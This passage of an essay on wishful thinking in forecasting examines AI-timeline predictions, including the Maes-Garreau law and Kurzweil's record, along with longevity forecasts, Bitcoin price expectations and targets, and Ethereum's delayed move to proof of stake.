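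AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later edited the collection and tried another method. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group removed survey results, duplicates and predictions that the same person repeated within ten years, and added some missing predictions. This left 65 predictions, though not the same 65 that Sotala counted. The correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted number of years until AI was −0.017.

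If the strong form of the law held, three people aged 30, 50 and 70 in 2000 who all expected to live to 80 would have predicted AI in 2050, 2030 and 2010. Each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by a year, giving a correlation of −1. The observed correlation was −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in the forecasts. In a sample of 65, chance could easily hide a true correlation of −0.2, so a weak version of the law could have gone undetected, but a strong one could not.

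AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* counts this as evidence that wishful thinking has little influence on AI predictions in general. The test is too narrow to support that conclusion, because it can detect only a wish that grows more urgent with age. If hope moves everybody's predicted date ten years earlier, the correlation between age and date does not change. A 30-year-old who wants to be famous for building AI, or to live in a more interesting world, may be as biased as a 70-year-old who wants AI to keep them alive.

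The MIRI collection may also be a poor sample for testing whether fear of death affects forecasts. AI Impacts points out that such a fear should mostly affect forecasts of things that might prevent death, such as uploading or the singularity, and human-level AI does not obviously do so. Maes's colleagues thought human-level AI would lead to the singularity almost at once. Many of the people in the MIRI collection presumably did not expect this, and their forecasts would dilute any effect among those who did. Nobody seems to have repeated Maes's test on committed transhumanists and kept the data.

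AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. This check would account for hopes unrelated to age but, like the election polls, could not show that hope caused the forecasts.

### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. About 36% of the 95 dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work look important, but too far away for anyone to prove it wrong before the predictor retires.

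AI Impacts found that people writing before and after 2000 expected about the same wait for human-level AI, so the expected date has moved later over time. But all six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

A career motive would lead forecasters to keep placing human-level AI the same distance away, but so would ignorance. Someone who can't measure how much work remains may give a round figure like twenty years, and a later forecaster who knows no more may repeat it. AI forecasters got almost no feedback until recently, and Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge poorly when feedback is scarce.

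By 2012, 15 of the dated predictions had already failed, all of them by being too early. This is much weaker evidence of optimism than it looks, because until human-level AI arrives, a forecast can fail only by being too early. A forecast of 2150 may be wrong by a century, but that error can't appear in the data yet.

AI Impacts compared public predictions of human-level AI with surveys of similar people. In about half the surveys, respondents gave dates roughly a decade later than the public predictions, and in the rest they gave similar dates. In one comparison, the median date was 2051 in AI researchers' public statements and 2062 among those who answered a survey. This may be a selection effect, with people who hold exciting views being more likely to publish them, or the same people may give earlier dates in public than they would anonymously. The data cannot distinguish between these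 explanations because the two groups contain mostly different people.

### The mistake in the expert comparison

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a misread spreadsheet, and they repeated it in 2014. Grace discovered the error when she noticed that the public data had no column dividing experts from non-experts (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016).

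The column "expert authority" was one of eight categories for how a person had arrived at a prediction. It seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons, and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. It had 62 entries and left out 33 predictions, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. An AI researcher who built a model was therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had mistakenly used the column to separate experts from non-experts.

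Grace found that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously mislabeled, although another 30 were dubious for other reasons. The labels had some value but were too muddled to support the conclusion. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field. Among futurists, 47% of predicted dates fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13% among people outside futurism and AI research. Researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) were more optimistic than other AI researchers. The groups are tiny, however. The lifespan tests did not use the faulty column, so the error does not affect them.

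### Scoring Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on text and speech recognition, is probably the best-known transhumanist forecaster. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, which make his record easier to check than those of most enthusiasts. For most of these forecasts, he extrapolates the steady growth in computing power and then guesses what people will do with it.

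Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, because the round ten-year horizon was plainly approximate. Their verdicts split almost evenly between right and wrong. A separate group, recruited through the site Youtopia, was harsher, but that exercise was neither blinded nor randomised. In reviews he had commissioned himself, Kurzweil scored 102 out of 108 in one version and 127 out of 147 in another.

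For 2019, 34 assessors made 3,078 judgments on 105 statements. Slashdot reported the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Forecasts and assessors | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| For 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| For 2009, Kurzweil's own reviews | 86% and 94% | – | – |
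| For 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Part of the gap between Kurzweil's scores for his forecasts and everyone else's may come from how the scorers divided up the text. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, one assessor describes a forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. He marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got a point for the part about local roads, whereas someone who scored the sentence as a whole would have given him nothing.

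Vague wording also allows generous readings, which Kurzweil has more reason than a stranger to choose, and he may have known about products that the volunteers had never come across. But it is hard to explain the gap between 42% and 86% this way, and Armstrong and colleagues concluded that he made poor use of feedback. They thought 42% was impressive for such specific forecasts, and advised readers to trust his model more than his judgment. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, found that poor forecasters commonly failed to evaluate their past errors seriously, and tended to use a few selected successes to promote their next set of predictions.

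Wishful thinking can therefore affect how a forecast is scored as well as the forecast itself. A forecaster who believes he was right 90% of the time has no reason to predict later dates next time.

These percentages have no baseline. Nobody asked a comparable group of engineers in 1999 to forecast the same things, so we cannot tell whether 42% is good. The assessors in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* also had instructions to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, and the statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist.

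The fall from 42% to 24% is probably partly due to a change in the scoring rules. Forecasts for 2009 counted as correct if they came true up to two years late, while those for 2019 had to be true in 2019.

Kurzweil predicted AI companions well. *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019* reprints his forecast that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with "automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers, and lovers". Companion chatbots such as XiaoIce and Replika already had millions of users by then.

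He did much worse on virtual reality. He expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images, projected through displays in people's glasses or contact lenses. Every assessor who judged that prediction marked it false, and such calls were still not routine by late 2026. He also expected carbon nanotube circuits to be common by 2019, but computers still ran on silicon.

A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that, in these results, Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. Speech transcription and translation apps good enough for ordinary conversation became available only in the few years before 2020, and the commenter doubted that anyone extrapolating from the methods of 1999 would have predicted them. Another commenter recalled that in the 1980s Kurzweil had predicted a computer would beat the best human chess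 player in 1998. It happened in 1997, a year earlier than he predicted.

If a wish to survive were driving his errors, they should be largest in the forecasts that mattered to his survival. His forecasts about biology were poor, but so were those about virtual reality and nanotubes, which would not have kept him alive. A general belief that technology advances faster than it does would explain these errors just as well.

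### Where the 2029 forecast stands

Kurzweil's most famous forecast puts human-level AI in 2029. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, traces the forecast to 1999, and according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, he still stood by it in September 2026. He will turn 81 in 2029. His forecast fits the strong form of the Maes-Garreau law well, but one or two in ten of any large group of forecasters would also fit it, and he has not moved the date as he has aged.

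Kurzweil's date was near the middle of public forecasts, despite its reputation for eccentricity. The median date in the MIRI collection is 2030, both in Armstrong's reading of the original entries and after AI Impacts' edits. Surveys of broader samples of experts gave later dates, so if human-level AI does arrive around 2030, the self-selected enthusiasts will have been closer.

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala warned that predicted dates for human-level AI would be much less reliable if building it required new insights and not just more work. AI systems have since improved so much that Kurzweil's date now looks far more plausible.

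Whether Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 comes true will depend partly on which version we score. He has written that a computer will pass the Turing test by then, meaning that judges will mistake it for a person in conversation. Chatbots already pass short versions of this test. He has also predicted, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, that includes plumbing and nursing, so this version could easily fail even if most people agreed by then that human-level AI had arrived.

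A fixed date can also hide a change in the forecast. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as expecting people to multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045 by merging with machines. A 2026 account on itmania.hu gives the same year but a million-fold increase. If both reports are accurate, the predicted increase has shrunk by a factor of a thousand.

Kurzweil's reasoning has held up less well than his 2029 date. He had expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain by 2019. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, his trend implied about 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 in 2023, but his own data showed roughly a hundredth of that. AI developers made up some of the difference by spending far more than $1,000. If the 2029 forecast proves correct, Kurzweil will deserve credit for expecting computing power to matter so much, but somewhat less for the calculation that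 produced the year.

### Forecasts of radically longer lives

Forecasts of life extension are a better place than forecasts of AI to look for bias caused by the wish to survive, because life extension would save the forecaster directly. The usual milestone is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. Someone who reached it in good health would stop getting closer to death from ageing but could still die in an accident.

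Kurzweil now expects this by 2032, when he will be 84, according to *By 2032, we will defeat aging* (Gefen, 2026) and *Will aging end by 2032?* (The News International, 2026). He expects AI to speed up medical research enough to make it possible. Gefen writes that scientists are intrigued but "far from convinced".

Kurzweil has been wrong about life expectancy before. In 1999 he forecast that expected lifespan would be "over one hundred" by 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with the actual American figure of 78.9 years. American life expectancy was about 77 in 1999, so he was forecasting a rise of at least 23 years in two decades, or more than one year per calendar year. It rose by about two years in total.

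Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist, did more than anyone to popularise escape velocity. He argues that ageing is an accumulation of several kinds of damage to cells and tissues, and that doctors could repair the damage periodically without fully understanding its causes. In 2004 he suggested that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. In 2011 he gave even odds of bringing ageing under decisive medical control within about 25 years, and in 2021 he gave even odds of reaching escape velocity by 2036.

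The last two forecasts point to the same year, so his date did not slip over that decade. He also stated a probability, which Kurzweil rarely does. He will be 73 in 2036, so his forecasts may be hopeful, but they could also be promotional, because he has spent much of his career raising money for this research and has said that progress depends on funding. The claim about the 1,000-year-old is almost useless for scoring his accuracy, because it cannot fail until everyone who was 60 in 2004 has died, and those people are now 82.

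Two other researchers on ageing, the biologist Steven Austad and the demographer S. Jay Olshansky, bet against each other in 2000 on a much slower forecast. Each put $150 into a fund, and they doubled their stakes in 2016. Austad's heirs collect the fund if somebody has reached the age of 150 with a sound mind by 2150, and Olshansky's heirs collect it otherwise. The two men hoped that investment growth would turn the fund into hundreds of millions of dollars.

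Neither man expects to live long enough to collect, so neither has the usual reason to want an early date. Austad is the optimist, yet he bet only that one person would reach 150 within a century and a half. He could win easily even if Kurzweil's and de Grey's dates were both wrong by fifty years. However, the stakes were small, and the bet made both men well known for their positions, so each has some reputation to protect.

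The mortality data so far favour Olshansky. Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122, still has the longest confirmed lifespan. In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues reported in *Nature Aging* that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall between 1990 and 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They judged it unlikely that more than 15% of women or 5% of men would live to 100.

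Part of the reason is that rich countries have already prevented most early deaths. Saving an infant adds eighty years to one life, but saving an 85-year-old from a heart attack adds only a few, because cancer, dementia or another heart attack is likely to follow soon. Even completely curing one major disease of old age would raise average life expectancy by only a few years.

Optimists can reply that experts have announced limits before and been wrong. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that female life expectancy in whichever country had the highest had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, passing one supposed ceiling after another. That is a good reason to distrust a confident limit, but it gives little support to forecasts of escape velocity in 2032. Three months a year is a quarter of the rate required, and the figure is for life expectancy at birth.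 The remaining life expectancy of people who are already old has grown more slowly.

De Grey's stronger reply is that all these data come from a world in which nobody has treated ageing itself. We cannot use past death rates to predict how well a treatment would work if it repaired the damage behind many diseases at once. Olshansky and colleagues accept the principle, and called radical life extension implausible this century unless ageing can be markedly slowed. They and de Grey therefore disagree mostly about whether such a treatment is close, and there is little evidence either way. Several drugs extend the lives of mice, usually modestly, but no treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing in people enough to extend their lives substantially.

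AI could shorten the search for a treatment, but researchers would still have to test whether people who take it live longer. A trial in 70-year-olds takes years to show a clear difference in deaths, and 2032 is six years away. Longevity escape velocity also depends on treatments that do not exist yet, since each year's medicine only has to keep a person alive until the next improvement. If Kurzweil announced in 2032 that it had arrived, the death rates of people then in their seventies and eighties might not show whether he was right until the 2050s.

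## Bitcoin holders and the price of Bitcoin

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or government issues. The exchanges where people trade it publish its price at all hours, so a forecast of its price is far easier to score than a forecast that people will live longer. If someone says in January that a bitcoin will be worth $250,000 by the end of the year, anyone can check on December 31 whether they were right.

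Many holders have a lot at stake in the price of Bitcoin. Weber, Candia and colleagues (2026) found in *Do You Even Crypto, Bro?* that the average American owner of cryptocurrency (Bitcoin and its imitators) kept 19% of their financial wealth in it, and about one owner in five kept more than half. Some also gave political reasons for owning it, such as wanting to be independent of banks. Friendships can be at stake too. Protos reported in *All bitcoin models destroyed* that Giovanni Santostasi, who had won a following among Bitcoin enthusiasts with a bullish price formula, later endorsed a similar formula for a smaller coin. One of his best-known supporters then blocked him on social media.

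The price also depends directly on what people believe about it. If enough people believe a high forecast and buy, the price goes up, so holders can be right for a while because they persuaded others. This makes it harder to tell a biased forecast from a shrewd one.

### What owners and non-owners expect

Weber and colleagues sent their questions to a panel of about 80,000 American households that record their shopping for a market research company. Between 15,000 and 25,000 people answer each quarterly survey. In 2021, 2022 and 2025 the researchers asked whether people owned cryptocurrency and what return they expected over the next 12 months from cryptocurrency, stocks, bonds, gold and other assets.

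In the third quarter of 2021, owners on average expected cryptocurrency to return 22%, while non-owners expected 7%. In the second quarter of 2025, owners expected 13.8% and non-owners 4.7%. About half of the non-owners who answered in 2021 expected a return of roughly zero. Some owners expected 100%, the highest answer allowed. Hardly anyone in either group expected a loss.

Weber and colleagues found no such gap for other assets. In 2022, gold owners expected gold to return 9.9%, and non-owners expected 10.3%. Owners and non-owners of stocks and bonds also had similar expectations. Gold owners also want the price to rise, so a financial stake alone does not seem enough to produce a gap as large as the one for cryptocurrency.

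Political identity doesn't obviously explain the difference either. After adjusting for income, age and other characteristics, libertarians were about 7 percentage points more likely than Democrats to own cryptocurrency, and also about 7 points more likely to own gold. But voting for a party is only a rough measure of how much someone cares about an asset, and Bitcoin may inspire a loyalty that gold does not.

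When asked for a cryptocurrency forecast in 2021, 54% of owners and 87% of non-owners answered "I don't know", so the comparison covers only 46% of owners and 13% of non-owners. The non-owners who did answer may include many people who had looked at cryptocurrency and decided against it.

Both groups were too optimistic, and owners were further off. Bitcoin fell sharply in 2022, and in a Pew survey that Weber and colleagues cite, 46% of Americans who had invested in cryptocurrency said their investments had done worse than they expected. In June 2026, about a year after the 2025 survey, Bitcoin dropped below $60,000 (The Korea Times, *Bitcoin drops below $60,000 for first time since October 2024*, 2026). But this is a small sample of a very volatile price. Bitcoin more than doubled in both 2023 and 2024, so an owner who expected a 22% gain in either year would have been much too cautious.

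### Why owners are more optimistic

People who expect high returns may be more likely to buy cryptocurrency, which would be a selection effect. Owning it may instead make people more optimistic about it, which would be desirability bias. Or owners may know more than other people, in which case their higher forecasts might be justified.

Weber and colleagues tested part of this with a randomized experiment in the 2025 survey. They told one group that Bitcoin had returned 14.3% over the past 12 months, showed another a chart of its price over the same period, and gave a control group no information. Other groups received information about the stock market, inflation or GameStop, a highly speculative stock.

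People who read the 14.3% figure raised their expected return on cryptocurrency by about 3 percentage points compared with the control group, and those who saw the chart raised it by about 1 point. Both groups also wanted to put about 6.3% of their wealth into cryptocurrency, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Roughly 11% of respondents had owned some before the experiment, and in later surveys both groups were about 2.5 points more likely than the control group to own some.

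These results support the view that optimism leads to buying. They also suggest how a boom can sustain itself, as news of past gains attracts new buyers, who push the price up further. Weber and colleagues cite a consistent finding by Kogan and others that small investors tend to buy cryptocurrency after its price has risen, but do the opposite with stocks and gold.

However, the link between expectations and purchases was weaker than this suggests. People who saw a chart of the stock market became 2.3 points more likely to own cryptocurrency without raising their forecasts for it. People who learned that GameStop had returned 60% raised their forecasts for cryptocurrency by about 2.5 points but were not clearly more likely to buy any. Few people start or stop owning cryptocurrency between surveys, so some of these results may be noise. Two earlier experiments, in 2021 and 2022, split people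 among 18 kinds of information and gave no consistent results.

The experiment could not show whether owning cryptocurrency makes people more optimistic. To test that, researchers would have to give some out at random, much as Mayraz did with stakes in the price of wheat. Ownership could easily be both a cause and a result of optimism. An optimist might buy some Bitcoin, want its price to rise, and become more optimistic as a result.

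The evidence gives less support to the idea that Bitcoin owners are more optimistic because they know more. Stock owners also seem to know more about their asset than non-owners, since 53% of them were willing to forecast its return, compared with 23% of non-owners. Yet the two groups expected about the same return. Knowing past prices may also be of little use. Baquero (2026), in *Bitcoin Price Prediction*, reviewed the research and found no peer-reviewed model that could reliably beat a forecast of no price change one to six months ahead across different market conditions. It is hard to see what Bitcoin owners could have known that justified expecting a return 15 points higher than everyone else did over a year.

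Prior opinions strongly affected how people used the information in Weber's experiment. Some non-owners had said they didn't know enough about cryptocurrency to buy it. After learning about the 14.3% return, they raised the share of their wealth they wanted to put into cryptocurrency by 5.8 percentage points. Those who had called it a bad investment raised theirs by only 0.9 points.

People can also choose which information reaches them. Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins studied about 400,000 users of StockTwits, a social network for investors. Users who were bullish about a stock were five times as likely as bearish users to follow other users who were bullish about it. Over 50 days, the bullish users saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than the bearish users did. The study was about stocks rather than Bitcoin, and people may choose like-minded company without becoming more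 biased. But investors who formed their beliefs this way earned lower returns, which suggests that they were missing useful information.

### Price targets for the end of 2025

Bitcoin reached a record of $126,080 in October 2025, according to DL News' *Just how bad were 2025 Bitcoin price predictions* (2025). On December 31 it traded at $87,474, down more than 6% for the year (Reuters' *Bitcoin set for first yearly loss since 2022* (2025)). Several of its best-known backers had expected far higher prices.

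The investment company Bitwise, which managed $11 billion of clients' money, predicted in *The Year Ahead* (2024) that Bitcoin would trade above $200,000 at some point in 2025. It described its predictions as its "best informed estimate". The other forecasts in the table come from DL News. Tom Lee, an analyst, became chairman of BitMine in June 2025, and the company went on to buy more than $12 billion of Ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Arthur Hayes co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Michael Saylor co-founded Strategy, which holds more than $59 billion of Bitcoin, the most of any company.

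| Forecaster | When | Forecast for 2025 | Compared with the October peak | Compared with the year-end price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwise | December 2024 | Above $200,000 during the year | 59% too high | – |
| Lee | January | $250,000 by year-end | 98% too high | 186% too high |
| Lee | September | $200,000 before year-end | 59% too high | 129% too high |
| Saylor | October 29 | About $150,000 at year-end | – | 71% too high |
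| Hayes | Late November | $200,000 by year-end | – | 129% too high |
| Lee | Late November | Above $100,000 by year-end | – | At least 14% too high |

Bitcoin was trading slightly below $100,000 when Lee made his January forecast. A prediction of no change would have been about 14% too high, as was the lower forecast he made in November.

All these forecasters stood to gain if other people bought cryptocurrency, so their targets may have been promotional. Hayes had little to lose by being wrong. When he repeated his $200,000 forecast in November, with the price below $90,000, he said, "If I'm wrong, it doesn't matter." Outsiders may treat a large holder's confidence as a sign that he knows something they don't, much as traders did in the laboratory markets where wishful thinking spread.

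Saylor's company has mostly acted as if he believes in Bitcoin. It had sold none for several years until it disclosed a sale of 32 bitcoins in 2026, a tiny part of its holdings. The Korea Times reports that even this sale shook other investors' confidence. A holder that large can't sell much without lowering the value of what it keeps, so holding on is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be for someone with a few coins. Holding on also tells us little about whether Saylor really expected $150,000 by December. An investor might reasonably hold Bitcoin for a small chance of an enormous gain while thinking the price will probably be lower next year.

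In mid-2025, Bitwise became less confident that two other cryptocurrencies would reach new records but kept its $200,000 target for Bitcoin, according to The Block's *Bitwise sticks to $200,000 bitcoin forecast for 2025* (2025). Bitcoin's highest price at that point was $112,000.

DL News blames the missed forecasts on unforeseen economic trouble, including new American tariffs. But 2025 was not especially unlucky compared with Bitcoin's earlier losing years. Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Fatigue Sets In as Token Heads for Fourth Annual Loss* (2025) notes that it was the first that did not coincide with a major scandal or industry meltdown.

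The forecasts for 2024 were much better, so it would be unfair to judge holders by 2025 alone. DL News' *How Bitcoin predictions from Cathie Wood, Mike Novogratz, and Michael Saylor* (2024) reports that Bitwise correctly predicted a new record and a price above $80,000. In October 2023, Hayes predicted a price of about $70,000 by the end of 2024, more than double the price at the time. His forecast was too low, as Bitcoin passed $100,000 for the first time in December 2024.

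Other forecasters kept the same price target but postponed the date. In 2018 the venture capitalist Tim Draper predicted that Bitcoin would reach $250,000 in 2022. When it didn't, he predicted the same price for the end of 2023, and then for the end of 2024. He cut his forecast to $120,000 in November 2024, a month before the deadline.

Forecasts for 2026 also look far too high. DL News quotes Hayes as expecting $750,000 to $1 million by year-end, and ARK Invest, an investment firm with large cryptocurrency holdings, as expecting $500,000. In October, *Bernstein Says $125,000 by December* (Daodu, 2026) reported that the research firm Bernstein still expected a rise of 45% by December. Instead, Bitcoin fell to $43,303 on December 5, according to *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026).

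These examples don't show how biased the average holder is, because journalists tend to report the boldest targets. Forecasters with a smaller direct stake made similar mistakes. Analysts at Standard Chartered, a large British bank, moved their target for 2024 from $120,000 to $150,000 and then to $125,000, and all three were too high. They may have wanted to attract clients, but they may also have been extrapolating from the same past gains as everyone else.

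### The stock-to-flow model

Many optimistic forecasts relied on a formula called stock-to-flow, which an anonymous analyst known as PlanB applied to Bitcoin in 2019. The formula divides the number of coins that exist (the stock) by the number created in a year (the flow). Investors have long used this ratio to measure the scarcity of gold and other commodities.

About every four years, Bitcoin's software halves the rate at which it creates new coins. Before the halving in April 2024, there were about 19.7 million coins and roughly 328,000 new ones a year, so the ratio of existing coins to new ones was 60. The halving raised it to about 120. PlanB fitted a curve to past prices in which the total value of all bitcoins was proportional to this ratio raised to the power of 3.3. On that curve, doubling the ratio multiplies the total value by 2^3.3, or about ten.

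The formula matched past prices well, but so would almost anything else that grew over the same years, because the ratio and the price have both risen over time. There have been only four halvings, so there is little data to separate the effect of scarcity from the general trend. The halving schedule has also been public since Bitcoin began. If scarcity reliably made the price rise tenfold, investors should buy before each halving and push the price up in advance.

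Baquero describes a 2024 study in which Shelton tested the stock-to-flow model on data that had not been used to fit it. The model had "limited to no ability" to predict returns, and its apparent success on the original data disappeared once Shelton accounted for changes over time. Shelton did find that an investment strategy combining stock-to-flow with several other signals made money on new data, but nobody has repeated that result.

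PlanB's own forecasts had already failed by then. According to Protos, he predicted several times between 2021 and 2023 that Bitcoin would reach $100,000, which it did only in December 2024. He has continued to promote the model, forecasting prices of $250,000 to $1 million for 2024 to 2028, and some of his posts have had more than 500,000 views.

PlanB has also changed what the model is supposed to predict. Baquero found that PlanB moved from specific prices to average prices between halvings, and then from price to "value". In April 2026, PlanB wrote that Bitcoin was extremely undervalued. Once the model predicts only value, no price can prove him wrong, because he can always say that the market is wrong. This goes further than Kurzweil, who protected his record in a similar way by scoring vague forecasts generously.

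None of the popular posts that Baquero examined mentioned Shelton's results. He found the posts with an AI search tool rather than by random sampling, so we can't tell how common this omission is. But some users of the same social network have pointed out statistical problems with Bitcoin models that academic papers had not addressed.

### Sceptics who predicted collapse

Some forecasts by Bitcoin's critics have been even less accurate than those of its supporters. In December 2013 Mark Williams, who taught finance at Boston University, predicted that Bitcoin would trade below $10 by the first half of 2014, but it ended that June above $600.

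In March 2018, when a bitcoin cost around $10,000, the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff said that a price of $100 in ten years was much more likely than $100,000. Bitcoin went above $100,000 before the ten years were up, and in 2025 he admitted his mistake and examined it more openly than most Bitcoin optimists have examined theirs. He said he had expected the United States to regulate cryptocurrency more sensibly than it did, and had underestimated demand for it in the underground economy.

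Ulrich Bindseil and Jürgen Schaaf of the European Central Bank wrote in November 2022 that Bitcoin was on "the road to irrelevance". Its price was then about $17,000, and two years later it was nearly six times as high. Central banks issue the money that Bitcoin's supporters hope to replace, so their staff may have a motive to expect it to fail. But Bitcoin pays no interest or dividends, so someone with no stake could easily have concluded that it was worthless.

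Percentages make the sceptics' errors look smaller than they were, because a price forecast can't be more than 100% too low. Williams's forecast was about 98% too low and Lee's forecast of $250,000 was 186% too high, so Lee appears to have done worse. But Lee's forecast was wrong by a factor of about 3, and Williams's by a factor of more than 60.

Other sceptics gave no date. The investor Warren Buffett, whom Weber and colleagues quote, said that Bitcoin was "probably rat poison squared". That is an opinion about its worth, which no price can disprove. If he expected an eventual collapse, he could still be right. Sceptics also deserve credit for doubting other parts of the industry. Protos lists several that failed in 2022 alone, including the cryptocurrency Luna, the exchange FTX and the lender Celsius. Sceptics look worse if we judge them only on Bitcoin, the most successful cryptocurrency,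 than if we score their forecasts for the whole field.

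## Ethereum's delayed switch to proof of stake

The developers of Ethereum, the network whose currency is ether, were forecasting their own work, whereas Bitcoin holders were forecasting a price that none of them controlled. When the developers launched the network in July 2015, they planned to switch the system that secures it to proof of stake within about a year. They made the switch on September 15, 2022.

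Ethereum originally used proof of work, which Bitcoin still uses. Under proof of work, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the shared record and collects a reward. Rewriting the record would mean redoing the work, which makes cheating expensive. Under proof of stake, people called validators deposit some of the currency and take turns adding and approving blocks. They lose part of their deposit if they approve fraudulent transactions.

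Proof of stake was attractive mainly because it needs very little electricity. Forkast's *Vitalik Buterin speaks* (2021) compared Ethereum's energy use under proof of work to Portugal's, and put the expected saving at 99.95% or more. Most of the developers Locke interviewed in *Inside the Ethereum merge* (2022) named the environment as one of their main reasons for working on the switch.

### The difficulty bomb

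Miners earned their income from proof of work, so they had a reason to keep it going. To prevent this, the developers added a "difficulty bomb", code that makes mining steadily harder until nobody can produce a block. According to Marti Haynes, Klopfenstein and Nag, who helped design its last postponement, the bomb was also meant to keep the developers working on the switch.

Tual (2015) announced the bomb in *Ethereum Protocol Update 1* on August 4, 2015, and wrote that it "elegantly guarantees a hard-fork point in the next 16 months". A hard fork is an upgrade that everyone running the network's software must install. Tual expected miners to notice the bomb after about a year, around the time proof of stake would be ready. The network would remain useful for another three or four months before freezing in an "Ice Age".

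In slightly simplified form, the software set the difficulty of each new block like this:

difficulty = previous block's difficulty + r + ε

ε = 2^(⌊(block number − κ) / 100,000⌋ − 2)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The term r is the ordinary correction, which raises the difficulty when blocks arrive too quickly and lowers it when they arrive too slowly, in steps of 1/2048 of the current difficulty. This correction kept blocks about 13.3 seconds apart. The bomb is ε, which doubles every 100,000 blocks, or roughly every 15 days. At first the ordinary correction cancels the bomb, but miners begin to notice it once ε reaches about a tenth of one step.

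The offset, κ, was originally zero. Raising it makes the software calculate the bomb as if the network were younger. In June 2022, one step of the ordinary correction was about 6.8 trillion. For block 15,100,000, the offset then in force (10,700,000) would have given a bomb of 2^42, or 4.4 trillion, easily enough to slow the network. The developers raised the offset by 700,000 to 11,400,000, which undid seven doublings and so divided the bomb by 128, to 2^35, or 34 billion.

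They postponed the bomb six times:

| Upgrade | Date | Total offset (blocks) | Blocks added | Extra time at 13.3 seconds a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantium | October 16, 2017 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 15 months |
| Constantinople | February 28, 2019 | 5,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 10 months |
| Muir Glacier | January 2, 2020 | 9,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 20 months |
| London | August 5, 2021 | 9,700,000 | 700,000 | 3.5 months |
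| Arrow Glacier | December 9, 2021 | 10,700,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 months |
| Gray Glacier | June 30, 2022 | 11,400,000 | 700,000 | 3.5 months |

The offsets match the Ethereum Improvement Proposals (EIPs), the public documents in which developers describe each change. Marti Haynes and colleagues give the first two as 300,000 and 500,000 instead of 3,000,000 and 5,000,000. The table also omits an earlier change to the difficulty formula. After that change, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote that the Ice Age would come "very slowly indeed", according to CoinDesk's *Ethereum's Difficulty Bomb*.

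The bomb slowed the network before some of these postponements. *EIP-2384* (Conner, 2019) reported that the average gap between blocks had risen from 13.1 to 14.3 seconds since early October, and projected that it would exceed 30 seconds by February 2020. But the deadline could not force the developers to finish, because they could always propose a later one, and users had little choice but to accept it or let the network freeze. One critic published an Ethereum Improvement Proposal to remove the bomb altogether and give users back some power.

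### How far the forecasts slipped

On July 22, 2015, Tual (2015) made one of the earliest dated forecasts in *Frontier is coming*. He expected all of Ethereum's remaining stages "throughout the coming year", including Serenity, which would bring proof of stake. About a week later, CoinDesk's *Ethereum Launches Long-Awaited Decentralized App Network* reported that Serenity might be up to 12 months away.

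According to CoinDesk (2017), Buterin had estimated that the switch would come in late 2017, but by January of that year he preferred not to give timelines. In March 2018 another co-founder, Joseph Lubin, expected proof of stake within a year, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Co-Founder Joseph Lubin*. Later dates appear in proposals to postpone the difficulty bomb. In Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-3554*, James Hancock aimed for the switch, or another upgrade, to happen before December 2021. A few months later, in *EIP-4345*, Beiko, Hancock and Rush (2021) aimed for June 2022.

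The last column of the table gives the extra time as a percentage of the time originally allowed, the same formula used for Simon's chess forecast.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Late by | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tual | July 2015 | By July 2016 | 6 years 2 months | 615% |
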